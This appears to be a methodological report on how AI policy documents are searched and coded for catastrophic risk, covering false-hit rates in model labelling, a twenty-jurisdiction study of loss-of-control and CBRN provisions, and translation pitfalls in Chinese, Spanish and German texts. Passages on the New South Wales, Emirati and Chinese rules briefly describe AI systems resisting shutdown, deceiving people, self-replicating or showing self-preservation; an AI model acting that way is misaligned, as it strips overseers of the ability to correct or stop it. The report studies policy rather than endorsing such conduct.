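Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents discuss loss of control. A model flags all 20, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49 documents. Only 29 per cent of the 69 flagged documents discuss loss of control. A researcher who published the raw result would report that 6.9 per cent of the documents discuss the subject, when the true figure is 2 per cent.

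The model would still have labelled 95.1 per cent of the documents correctly. But a model that never flagged anything would have labelled 98 per cent correctly, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

| False-hit rate | False hits among 980 documents | Share of flagged documents that are really on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 67% |
| 5% | 49 | 29% |
| 10% | 98 | 17% |

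Misses affect the total much less. If the model found only 18 of the 20 documents, the number flagged would fall from 69 to 67. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about a system that estimates how much banned material people see on an online platform. When violations are rare, labelling errors push the estimate upwards, so the system's developers concentrate on reducing false hits.

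The paper also gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *f* is the false-hit rate and *r* is the probability that the model catches a relevant document. In the example, (0.069 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) gives the correct 2 per cent. But the result depends heavily on *f*. Assuming that *f* is 4 per cent gives an estimate of 30 relevant documents, while assuming 6 per cent gives 10. A check on six documents can't distinguish between these rates.

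The model flagged 38 federal documents as discussing AI pursuing its own goals. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the documents that do not discuss this subject, only about four of the 38 would be correct. At 1 per cent, about 31 would be correct. The count for dangerous capabilities is less sensitive to such errors, because about 93 of the 123 flagged documents would be correct even at a 5 per cent rate.

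The real false-hit rate must differ between risks. The model flagged none of the 684 documents for AI welfare and only nine for multi-agent risks, so its false-hit rate for these two subjects can't be much above 1 per cent. Ordinary laws contain little that resembles either subject, but they often mention ethical standards, which are part of the definition of AI pursuing its own goals. The false-hit rate for that risk is therefore probably higher, though it can't be much above 5.6 per cent, the share of documents the model flagged for it.

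False hits can also create a difference between regions. Suppose that five of 50 European strategies and five of 50 African strategies discuss loss of control, and that a model finds all ten. If the European texts contain more language about oversight, the model might also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the remaining European strategies but only 2 per cent of the remaining African ones. It would then flag nine or ten European strategies and about six African ones in total, and a researcher could easily conclude that European governments worry more about loss of control.

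*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often labelling errors by language models lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Hypothesis tests that used labels from the best models in the study led to a wrong conclusion about a third of the time. They more often missed real differences than found false ones. Current models are better, but the study found that high labelling accuracy did not remove the problem. It also found that 100 human labels worked better than 100,000 model labels for avoiding false differences.

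### Human review of the results

A person would need a day or two to read the 38 federal documents and remove false hits, and less time with supporting quotations. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, a person did this kind of check on every decision about whether a company acknowledged a risk.

People also independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used, measured agreement on the choice of specific risks. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two people. The model was therefore about as reliable as a human coder overall, though 500 passages may include very few on the rarest risks.

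With this method, the researchers found that 15 per cent of the companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged misalignment, their term for AI pursuing its own goals, while 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination. Because they had a category for misalignment and checked the labels, this is much better evidence of neglect than a low count from an unchecked model. However, the finding concerns companies rather than national strategies, and the search terms may have missed some passages.

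Reviewers need to know what kinds of false positives to expect. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) found that a model agreed well with people on a test set but later flagged more passages than the test results had predicted. One of the researchers read 60 flagged passages for each code and found that some discussed a criterion without applying it. In a national strategy, the equivalent might be "Debates about superintelligence are outside the scope of this plan." This sentence mentions superintelligence but shouldn't count as concern about it.

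Someone has to read documents that the model left out to find any it missed. If a person read 100 of the other 646 federal documents and found nothing on AI pursuing its own goals, there could still be up to about 19 such documents among the 646. National strategies are few enough for people to code all of them and use a model as a second reader. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) did this with guidance for American schools. Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with the human coders on 145 of 1,080 entries, and two researchers reviewed each disagreement. They sided with the model in 60 cases, fewer than half, and so corrected nearly 6 per cent of their table.

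### Fifty-six strategies and eight themes

x.Machina, a policy-mapping platform, produced the analysis of 56 national AI strategies that Spill republished from LSE Business Review. Its founders, Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers, scored each strategy on eight themes based on its text rather than on keywords, which suggests they used a language model or embeddings.

They combined the scores into two measures. One is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. The other is the emphasis on practical aims, including growth, innovation, public services and data. They then used all eight themes to sort the countries into four groups:

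- The largest group, which has a balanced profile with ethics and regulation prominent, includes France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea.
- A growth-oriented group includes the US, Britain, Brazil, Bangladesh, Italy and Sweden.
- China is in a group with India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore, whose strategies give more weight to the economy and public services.
- Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates touch only lightly on every theme.

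Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the usual division into American, European and Chinese models is a poor guide to what strategies emphasise. The result is useful, but none of the eight themes used to classify the strategies covers catastrophic risk, so however accurate the software was, it had no theme for a chapter on keeping control of advanced AI.

The choice of document also affects the result. Antoine and Chalmers used America's AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that using the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the US elsewhere on their map.

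*Most AI governance doesn't govern* shows how much results can depend on the choice of categories and documents. Its author scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 on 29 risks in eight groups, including "Alignment & Control" and "Long-term / Existential". Alignment and control had the highest average score, at 1.04, and existential risk had the fourth highest, at 0.67. In the federal documents on the MIT map, by contrast, AI pursuing its own goals is one of the rarer subjects. The author chose texts partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI and included the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3, so the company policies probably account for much of the high average.

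## Loss of control in the rules of twenty jurisdictions

The MIT governance map covers mostly American texts, whereas *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Josephine Schwab and four colleagues, excludes the United States. The researchers searched other governments' laws, guidance, strategies and bills for mentions of loss of control and CBRN uplift, judging passages by their meaning. They found both risks, but much less often than fundamental rights or cyberattacks. Governments describe loss of control in such different ways that a keyword search would miss some of the clearest cases.

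### The jurisdictions and their documents

The study covers Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the UK and the EU. None of them hosts a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Schwab and colleagues set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. By outside estimates, neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada has trained a model with that much computation.

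This criterion excludes the US and China, whose governments could regulate the leading developers directly. It also excludes SB 53, a 2025 California law whose duties depend explicitly on "catastrophic risk". The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for regional spread and partly because they could read the languages, and they warn against generalising to other countries.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official gazettes, legal databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept 101 texts, which they call instruments, and extracted the provisions that fell into four areas:

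- duties to assess risks that could disrupt a whole sector or lead to a serious accident
- tests of AI models and systems, and checks on claims about them
- prohibitions, and monitoring for breaches and serious incidents
- duties to report serious incidents

This produced 382 provisions, 85 of them in binding law. Each section of an instrument normally counts as one provision, so a code of practice with ten relevant sections counts as ten, while a guideline that contains the same demands in a single section counts as one.

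The researchers left out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules in these fields, so nobody could distinguish a missing rule from a secret one. The exclusion is sensible, but it probably affects CBRN uplift more than any other subject, because security agencies do much of the work on CBRN weapons.

### Why the search for two risks comes first

To be included in the study, a text had to define general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or contain provisions on risks specific to general-purpose AI. Most texts also had to direct somebody to do something, so a report that only described risks did not qualify. Schwab and colleagues then removed expired and withdrawn texts and classified the rest by legal form.

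The study treated only loss of control and CBRN uplift as "brightlines". A provision on either one was enough to qualify a text as relevant to general-purpose AI. The stated reason is that both risks come with advanced general capabilities and don't arise from narrow systems. The study's definition of loss of control covers systems that people can't correct or shut down, systems that resist human oversight, and systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

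Coders checked each text for the two brightlines before considering whether it was specific to general-purpose AI in any other way. Many ethics codes cover AI as a whole and never mention general-purpose models. The researchers report that when coders reversed this order, they tended to set such codes aside before reaching clauses on machines that resist being shut down. The study excludes the Council of Europe's AI convention, which eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed, because it defines AI in general and mentions neither brightline.

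The researchers could only scan texts they had already found. The search terms listed in the paper cover general-purpose AI and the four areas of governance, but not the two brightline risks. The researchers could therefore have missed an old ethics code with one relevant sentence, although their searches of ministry websites would have found many such texts.

Selecting documents because they mention a risk also raises the share of documents in the study that mention it. Suppose a country has 40 documents on AI, of which two have a provision on loss of control, three others define general-purpose AI, and the remaining 35 contain nothing specific to general-purpose AI. Only the first five would enter the study. Loss of control would appear in 40 per cent of those, but in only 5 per cent of the country's documents on AI. The study's figures are therefore good evidence that such provisions exist,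 but they don't show how common the subject is in AI policy as a whole.

### What a confirmed absence covers

Schwab and colleagues recorded a confirmed absence in one of the four areas only after a complete search had found nothing there. A search was complete only if a researcher had examined every type of source and sent a report on the jurisdiction to an outside expert, and the expert had identified no further instruments. If the researchers weren't satisfied with a search, they recorded the coverage as uncertain. They add that a search with more resources, or one by native speakers, could still overturn a confirmed absence.

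The dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The researchers probably recorded absences for individual instruments as well as for jurisdictions, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations. In the paper's main table, 20 of the 80 are blank if France and Germany are judged on their domestic rules alone. The paper reports 78 absences for incident reporting. If each is a different instrument, the other 23 of the 101 instruments would contain all 27 provisions on that subject.

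For catastrophic risk, the bigger difficulty is that the dataset records confirmed absences by area of governance, not by risk. It records that Switzerland has no duty to assess systemic risks, but has no equivalent entry for loss of control. If no Swiss provision is labelled with that risk, a reader has to infer that Switzerland has no rules on it, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed absence.

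### Eleven provisions on each risk

Loss of control and CBRN uplift each appear in eleven provisions on risk assessment. Schwab and colleagues don't give the total number of provisions on risk assessment, but they report that 46 per cent of them put the duty on a public authority. Their counts for each jurisdiction add up to 29 such provisions, and only a total of 63 fits both figures.

| Risk | Provisions on risk assessment | Share of 63 |
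|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 | 46% |
| Fundamental rights | 21 | 33% |
| Cyber | 21 | 33% |
| Democracy and manipulation of society | 15 | 24% |
| Loss of control | 11 | 17% |
| CBRN uplift | 11 | 17% |
| Concentration of power | 5 | 8% |

The rows overlap because one provision can name several risks. Coders recorded a risk only if a specific passage supported it. A duty to assess "all serious risks" would therefore count as cross-cutting, even though a developer would have to consider loss of control to comply with it. The count of eleven measures how often texts name the risk, and more duties probably cover it in practice.

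Loss of control and CBRN uplift each appear in eleven provisions. At least five of the eleven come from the EU in each case, so each risk can appear in the risk-assessment rules of at most seven jurisdictions. Of the provisions on loss of control, five come from EU instruments and apply before a model's release, and another four put the duty on a public authority. Of those on CBRN uplift, six apply before release (five from the EU and one from Singapore), and three put the duty on public authorities, including one in Taiwan.

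These figures account for only nine of the eleven provisions for each risk. Yet the paper concludes that catastrophic risks appear only where rules apply to models before release or where an authority monitors them. Either the other two provisions are exceptions to this pattern or the paper leaves out part of the breakdown.

Anyone who divided eleven by 382 would understate how much the study found, because loss of control also appears outside risk assessment.

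| Area | Provisions | On loss of control | On CBRN uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 63 (implied) | 11 | 11 |
| Evaluation and verification | 136 | 4 require tests of whether people can stop or override a system | 2 require tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do |
| Prohibitions | 127 | Total not given; nearly three-quarters are Emirati | 1 |

The two provisions in the evaluation row are relevant to weapons but not limited to them. The paper gives no incident-reporting figures for either risk.

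A different jurisdiction leads in each of the three areas. The EU has the most provisions that require assessing loss of control, the UAE has the most that prohibit it, and the Australian state of New South Wales has three of the four on testing for it. A researcher who looked at only one area could easily conclude that one government takes the risk most seriously.

The study counts only one prohibition on CBRN uplift. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments prohibit most where they can extend an older law, as with sexual images of children, and least where they have none. But most countries have long banned biological and chemical weapons, whatever tools people use to make them. Such bans don't need to mention AI, and many fall under the security law that the study excludes, so the low count doesn't mean that governments allow people to build these weapons with AI.

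### What eight jurisdictions have

The **EU** has the most detailed rules on both risks. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists the systemic risks that the AI Act requires developers to assess, including major accidents, loss of control and CBRN uplift. According to the code's entry in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, over 1,000 stakeholders helped draft it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The code binds only the companies that sign it.

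Some of the EU's lead comes from the study's design. Schwab and colleagues built their categories from the AI Act and work by the OECD and the G7, and acknowledge that this favours the EU. A government that dealt with loss of control by funding research on keeping AI controllable might have no provision in any of the four areas.

The **UK** names more kinds of risk than any other jurisdiction outside the EU framework, but only in texts that recommend action, and only where the state does the monitoring itself. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how much models help people to do harm, but it has no statutory powers and depends on companies to submit their models. The UK's twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

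South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 and the decree under it impose binding duties on developers, and one threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. But the Act names no catastrophic risk. Coders linked it to cross-cutting risks, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. A count of mentions would therefore rank South Korea below the UK, even though the UK's recommendations are not enforceable. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but the paper's findings list one in the Korean Act.

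India has twenty provisions but only one on risk assessment. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include a provision on testing whether people can stop or override a system. Only one other jurisdiction has such a provision.

**Singapore** also has only one provision on risk assessment. It comes from AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework, and covers CBRN uplift. It can't be one of the eleven provisions on loss of control, because all of those that apply before release come from the EU. Singapore may still address loss of control elsewhere, since it publishes several guides to testing AI models.

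**Taiwan** published a framework in July 2026 that directs sectoral authorities to classify AI risks in fifteen domains, including CBRN weapons. The paper's main table shows that Taiwan has provisions on evaluation, but its text lists Taiwan among four jurisdictions with none.

**Kenya** has a national strategy, a code of practice and a bill, but no binding law on general-purpose AI. The bill's duties on developers would be among the most demanding in the sample if parliament passed it. Of the Kenyan duties that apply before a model's release, only the two that fall on public authorities might name loss of control or CBRN uplift.

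**South Africa** is confirmed to have no provisions on general-purpose AI in the four areas. Its government withdrew the only candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026. South African policy texts could still mention the risks, since a document that described human extinction in detail but required nothing would not have counted as a provision.

### One risk in four formulations

Schwab and colleagues use loss of control to show how differently governments can describe one risk. Their four examples have no threshold or trigger in common. The table adds a check of whether a search for the exact phrase "loss of control" would find each text.

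| Text | How it deals with the risk | Would the search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati ethics guidelines | AI should not be able to hurt or deceive people autonomously | No |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | Limits on self-replication, and switches that stop a system in real time | Probably not |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | A person must approve critical actions that an AI system would take by itself | Probably, through other passages |
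| EU code of practice | Developers must not proceed in certain circumstances | Yes |

The main Emirati text is *AI Ethics* (2022), a set of voluntary guidelines from MOCAI, the UAE ministry responsible for AI. It never uses the phrase "loss of control", but it covers the subject in several places. Under the guidelines, AI systems should stay controllable throughout their working lives, designated people should be able to override some of them, and it should always be possible to shut down a harmful system in extreme cases. The guidelines also say that humanity should keep the power to govern itself.

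The New South Wales framework requires government agencies to consider whether they can shut a system down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. This is perhaps the most concrete description of loss of control in the study. None of the terms Schwab and colleagues report from the framework contains the phrase "loss of control", though the phrase could appear elsewhere in the framework.

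The Indian case is less clear. The introduction to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describes systems that plan and carry out actions with minimal human supervision, but the search would miss this description. A government summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists "loss of control over AI systems" among the risks and recommends human oversight to reduce "loss-of-control risks" in sensitive and critical sectors. An exact search for "loss of control" would find the first phrase but miss the second because it is hyphenated. The guidelines themselves probably use similar words.

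The search would therefore find the EU and India but miss the UAE, and a researcher might conclude that Gulf states ignore the risk. Searching for "shut down" would work better for the UAE and probably for New South Wales, but it would also find office closures and power cuts. A careful search would also need "kill switch", "override", "self-replication" and "controllable".

With coding by meaning, the difficulty is deciding what counts as loss of control. The Emirati sentence that systems "should not be able to autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans" introduces four more specific points, on manipulation, lethal autonomous weapons, cutting corners on safety, and impartial decisions. A chatbot that lied to a customer about a refund would break the rule on deception, but its owner could still switch it off. By the study's definition, the guidelines on overriding and shutting down AI systems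 are better examples of loss of control.

The definition of loss of control affects the results because nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on it are Emirati. Some of these may also be duplicates. *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that Dubai's AI principles contain the same sentence about hurting, destroying or deceiving humans. The twenty-jurisdiction study maps Dubai separately from the federal government, so it may count that sentence twice. With a stricter definition and no duplicates, the UAE might lose its lead.

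Schwab and colleagues assigned each jurisdiction to one researcher and had outside experts verify the results, but they report no score for agreement between coders. A second coder could have shown how often the labels were open to doubt. For 471 of the 587 records, including some from translated texts, they used a language model to find candidate provisions and propose labels. A researcher then checked every proposal against the source, which removes wrong proposals but doesn't recover provisions the model missed.

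### Strategies in the dataset

Schwab and colleagues put national strategies, action plans and white papers in a separate category, "strategy scaffold". To be included, these texts didn't have to direct anyone to do anything, but they had to define general-purpose AI or contain provisions on its specific risks. Using the term in passing was not enough. The UK's 2021 strategy, which has a single sentence on AGI, would probably not have qualified.

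Across the dataset, 56 provisions are state commitments, promises that a government makes in a strategy or action plan. The paper describes several from strategies and action plans:

- Canada's 2026 strategy promises to expand the country's AI safety institute.
- Singapore's 2023 strategy commits the government to testing frontier models itself.
- Kenya's 2025 strategy promises a channel for reporting serious incidents, which the government has not yet set up.
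- An EU action plan of July 2026 promises money for evaluation, including of cybersecurity, by 2027.

Each of these could help with loss of control, but the paper doesn't report that any of them names it. India's guidelines, which the paper classifies as strategy scaffold, do address it. They could count as a national AI strategy under some definitions, because they cover the whole country and include an action plan, but India already has a 2018 document called its national strategy. A study limited to that document would miss the guidelines.

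Strategies missing from the dataset also provide weak evidence. Chile has had a national AI policy since 2021, yet the only Chilean text among the 101 instruments is a bill. If the search was complete, the policy probably neither defines general-purpose AI nor has a provision on either brightline. It could still mention a brightline as background.

Mentions of loss of control may be much more common than provisions on it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 168 combinations of a text and a group of risks. The text only mentioned the risks in 30 per cent of them, had substantive provisions in 10 per cent, and had provisions with enforcement in 2 per cent. About seven in ten of the combinations in which a text addressed the risks at all were therefore mentions only. Those texts are a different and less systematic selection, so the ratio may not hold for national strategies. But if it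 is even roughly similar, a study that counted only provisions would miss most of the strategies that mention loss of control.

Schwab and colleagues don't report how many of the eleven provisions on each risk come from strategies, and they release the provision records only on request. Their public list of the 101 instruments gives each one's category, date and source link, so another researcher could pick out the strategies and read them in full for mentions of loss of control.

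## Translation and the languages left out

Schwab and colleagues searched for rules in the language of each source, but most comparisons of national AI strategies use only English text. Researchers either read translations, in which a translator has already chosen between words such as "safety" and "security", or leave out strategies that have no English version. Both practices affect findings about catastrophic risk. For example, whether China's national AI strategy mentions AGI depends on how one translates six characters.

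### A Chinese term with two meanings

The six characters are 通用人工智能. The first two mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the other four mean "artificial intelligence", so the term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The difference is large, because an ordinary chatbot is general-purpose AI but not AGI.

The term 通用人工智能 occurs once in *新一代人工智能发展规划*, the national AI strategy that China's State Council issued in July 2017. It appears in a box of research topics, where the last of five topics listed under big data is data-driven mathematical models and theories of 通用人工智能. The grammar allows a third reading, in which "general" (通用) describes the models rather than the AI. Elsewhere in the plan, 通用 describes chips, software and technical standards, where it means "general-purpose" or "shared".

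The main argument for "general-purpose AI" is that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable AI, whereas "AGI" implies AI that resembles human cognition. CSET chose this rendering in its translation of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with a leading Chinese AI scientist, and gave this explanation in a translator's note. The position of the phrase in the 2017 plan also supports this rendering. The phrase does not appear in the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030, where a government that had decided to build AGI would probably have included it.

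The argument for translating the Chinese term as "AGI" starts with its origin. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told Kuo, a writer for *The Diplomat*, that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that Wang's colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Hannas and Chang, whose team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI, also report that writers use the two terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

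CSET's own specialists therefore disagree, although the translator's note refers readers to a study that Hannas and Chang co-wrote. The interview with Zhu is also a poor example of the note's general rule, because the general AI Zhu describes is much closer to AGI than to a chatbot. It must complete an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions based on its own values. Zhu's proposed test draws on tests of infant development.

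Usage across thousands of documents can't settle what officials meant by one phrase in 2017. "General-purpose AI" or "general models of AI" seems a more likely translation, because the surrounding topics are ordinary research problems. The table shows how each translation would affect a count.

| Rendering of the 2017 phrase | Who uses or supports it | Would a search for "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" find it? |
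|---|---|---|
| "common AI data models and theories" | DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) | No |
| "general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory" | The English version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs | No, because the words are in a different order |
| "general-purpose AI" | CSET's translators, for most uses of the term | No |
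| "AGI" | Hannas and Chang, for most uses of the term | Yes |

Four specialists in Chinese technology policy produced the DigiChina version. Its phrase "common AI data models" gives readers no reason to suspect a reference to AGI, so even a careful hand coder would probably record nothing. The translation also turns "mathematical models" into "data models".

Searching for AGI by name would also miss a passage that is arguably closer to the idea. Under "hybrid enhanced intelligence", the plan calls for systems whose learning and thinking approach or exceed human intelligence. These systems combine people with machines, so they aren't AGI in the usual sense, but someone looking for evidence that China wanted human-level AI in 2017 would learn more from this passage than from the six characters for AGI.

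### Whether AGI is central to Chinese policy

The translation matters to a larger dispute about what the Chinese government wants. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* connects the 2017 plan to a national commitment to AGI in 2025. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* cites an opposing essay, which argues that the 2017 plan did not include a goal of building AGI. The commenter finds the essay's case for "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as the better translation compelling.

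The essay is probably right about 2017. The Jamestown Foundation cites the phrase on mathematical models and another on AI with "strong generalization capabilities". But in machine learning, generalisation means handling examples that were not in the training data, which a good spam filter can also do. The article also claims that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not name 通用人工智能, although it quotes the 2017 phrase containing those characters.

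Its evidence from local governments is stronger. In 2020 the Beijing authorities backed a new institute for 通用人工智能, directed by Zhu, to build agents with people's core cognitive abilities. In May 2023 the city published measures to promote 通用人工智能. Most would help with existing large models, for example by pooling computing power, opening training data and supporting uses in medicine and finance. But the city also wanted to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through robots and brain-inspired systems. The same document seems to use the term both for technology that companies already had and for a more distant goal.

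For evidence of national policy, the article relies on a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry and the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025. The ministry discussed "general large models", and the AI+ policy promotes AI agents and large models across the economy. These are general-purpose technologies, and the article describes some of them as "AGI-adjacent". None of the phrases it quotes from the AI+ policy contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. This evidence shows that Beijing gives general-purpose AI a high priority, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing has made AGI a national goal.

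The five-year plan of March 2026 gives the Jamestown Foundation's argument better support. The plan encourages innovation in AI agents, robots and other technologies, then calls for exploring development paths for 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能发展路径). Beijing's 2023 measures use almost the same wording. By 2026 Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for years, so the government had little need to explore how to develop them. "AGI" is therefore the more natural translation here, although "exploring development paths" could also mean finding the best way to develop an existing industry.

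The forum post notes that the subject gets less than half a sentence in China's 140-page five-year plan, and concludes that the plan's drafters probably don't understand the subject's importance. The length of a mention is weak evidence of that here. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the plan as a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030, and provincial leaders' promotion usually depends partly on carrying out such plans. A short phrase in the plan can therefore lead to more spending and effort than a paragraph in an ordinary strategy.

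However, the five-year plan covers the whole economy, so it isn't a national AI strategy. A researcher who collected only strategies would find the 2017 phrase, which probably doesn't mean AGI, and miss the 2026 phrase, which probably does. Neither phrase concerns risk. Even if both mean AGI, they show only an ambition to develop it.

### Building a list of search terms in Chinese

Researchers can avoid relying on a translator's word choices by searching texts in their original language. Wasil and Durgin (2024) did this in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, which examines statements by leaders and experts in both countries. They started with 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) and used the results to find other terms, including 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.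 Wasil and Durgin followed a similar procedure for the United States.

Wasil and Durgin found people in both countries who worried about AGI, about AI that escapes human control, and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The Chinese examples include scientists at Peking University and a national standards committee. The committee's security requirements for generative AI tell companies to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The sentence quoted from the requirements doesn't mention AGI, existential risk or alignment, so Wasil and Durgin could not have found it by searching for sentences that contain those terms.

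Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats, and they didn't search national strategies specifically. They describe their method as neither systematic nor comprehensive. Their results show that such concerns exist in China, but not how common they are or whether they appear in the country's AI strategy. The method of starting with one term and collecting others from the results would work equally well for strategies, but it would need more terms, such as 失控 (loss of control), 超级智能 (superintelligence) and 强人工智能 (strong AI).

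A list like this can also produce false hits that an English speaker wouldn't expect. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple search can match the end of one word and the beginning of the next. The 2017 plan repeatedly uses 加强人工智能, which means "strengthen AI" and contains all five characters of 强人工智能 ("strong AI"). A search for "strong AI" in Chinese would return more than a dozen hits, all of them false. A search for 超级智能 ("superintelligence") would match a phrase about very powerful computing facilities for AI. Software that first divides the text into words would remove most of these errors, but somebody would still have to read the remaining passages.

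The plan may come closest to mentioning loss of control in a phrase that none of these terms would find. It calls for international research on common problems such as 机器人异化, which both English versions translate as "robot alienation". In philosophy, 异化 also describes something people have made that comes to have power over them, so the phrase may refer to robots that turn against people. The plan doesn't explain it, and the English wording sounds more like a problem of workers feeling isolated, so a coder working from either translation would have little reason to label it as loss of control.

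### When safety and security are the same word

English speakers who work on AI often distinguish safety from security. Safety usually means preventing an AI system from causing harm, including by accident or by escaping human control, while security usually means protecting a system or a country from attackers. Chinese uses 安全 for both, Spanish uses *seguridad* and German uses *Sicherheit*. A translator into English has to choose between the two words, even if the official who wrote the sentence didn't have one particular meaning in mind.

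One of the 2017 plan's goals for 2025 is 形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translates this as forming "safety assessment and control capabilities", while DigiChina has "security assessment and control capabilities". A count of "safety" would therefore include this goal in the first translation but not the second, and a count of "security" would do the reverse.

The difference is greater in the plan's section on supervising AI, which uses 安全 eight times including the heading.

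| Subject in the Chinese text | Foundation for Law and International Affairs | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of AI (heading) | safety | security |
| The nation | security | security |
| Protection system | safety | security |
| Monitoring and early warning | safety | security |
| Limits for AI development | safe | secure |
| Network technology | security | cybersecurity |
| Network protection | security | cybersecurity |
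| Certification | safety | security |
| **Total for "safe" or "safety"** | **5** | **0** |

A researcher using the first translation could conclude that the section is mainly about AI safety, while one using the second could conclude that China ignored safety and cared only about security. DigiChina's translators also translate 安全监管 inconsistently, as "security supervision" in this section and "safety supervision" in another.

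The choice of translation also affects searches for "controllable", one of the more useful English search terms for loss of control. In the same section, the plan aims to keep AI development within safe and controllable (安全可控) limits. DigiChina's translation keeps both ideas, but the Foundation's keeps only safety, so a search of its sentence for "controllable" would find nothing.

安全 can also cover political control of content. Wasil and Durgin show that the security requirements that include a warning about models copying themselves also list content that violates core socialist values among the main risks. A promise of more 安全 in a Chinese policy may therefore refer to accidents, hackers, censorship or several of these, and only the surrounding text can show which.

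*Seguridad de la IA* in Spanish and *KI-Sicherheit* in German can mean either the safety or the security of AI. Compounds such as *ciberseguridad* and *Cybersicherheit* are clearer because they refer to protecting computers from attack. Searching for other forms of these words can add false matches, since Spanish *seguro* also means "insurance" and German *sicher* also means "certain".

The effect of translating a term as "safety" or "security" depends on the study's categories. Faveri and Bhasin have a code called "Ensure Safety and Security", which could apply to either translation. The Athens study of ten keywords counted "safe" and "secure" separately, so its results for translated texts depend on the translator's word choice. The MIT governance map has a separate category for attacks on AI systems, and a language model could easily assign "AI security assessment" to it when the Chinese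 official meant tests of whether AI is dangerous.

### Strategies without an English version

Leaving out a language removes every mention in that language, whatever method the researchers use afterwards. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 countries with strategies and coded 74 texts. They report excluding eleven strategies that were not in English and list another ten as inaccessible, which accounts for the whole difference.

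But Faveri and Bhasin's appendix marks the strategies of twenty countries, not eleven, as non-English. Six of the countries are Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay), nine are European, four are Asian, and the last is Côte d'Ivoire. The subtraction also does not account for updated strategies, which they counted separately.

There are two likely explanations. English versions of nine of the twenty may have been available, with the appendix listing only the original language. Or the study may have excluded all twenty. The appendix names 83 countries with accessible strategies, so excluding those twenty would leave 63, and eleven updates would bring the total to 74. None of the countries cited as examples in the results is among the twenty, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

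The table shows what would remain of each region if they excluded all twenty. The Nordic-Baltic group overlaps with the EU.

| Region | Countries listed with a strategy | Inaccessible | Marked non-English | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| African Union | 17 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| European Union | 27 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Nordic-Baltic countries | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

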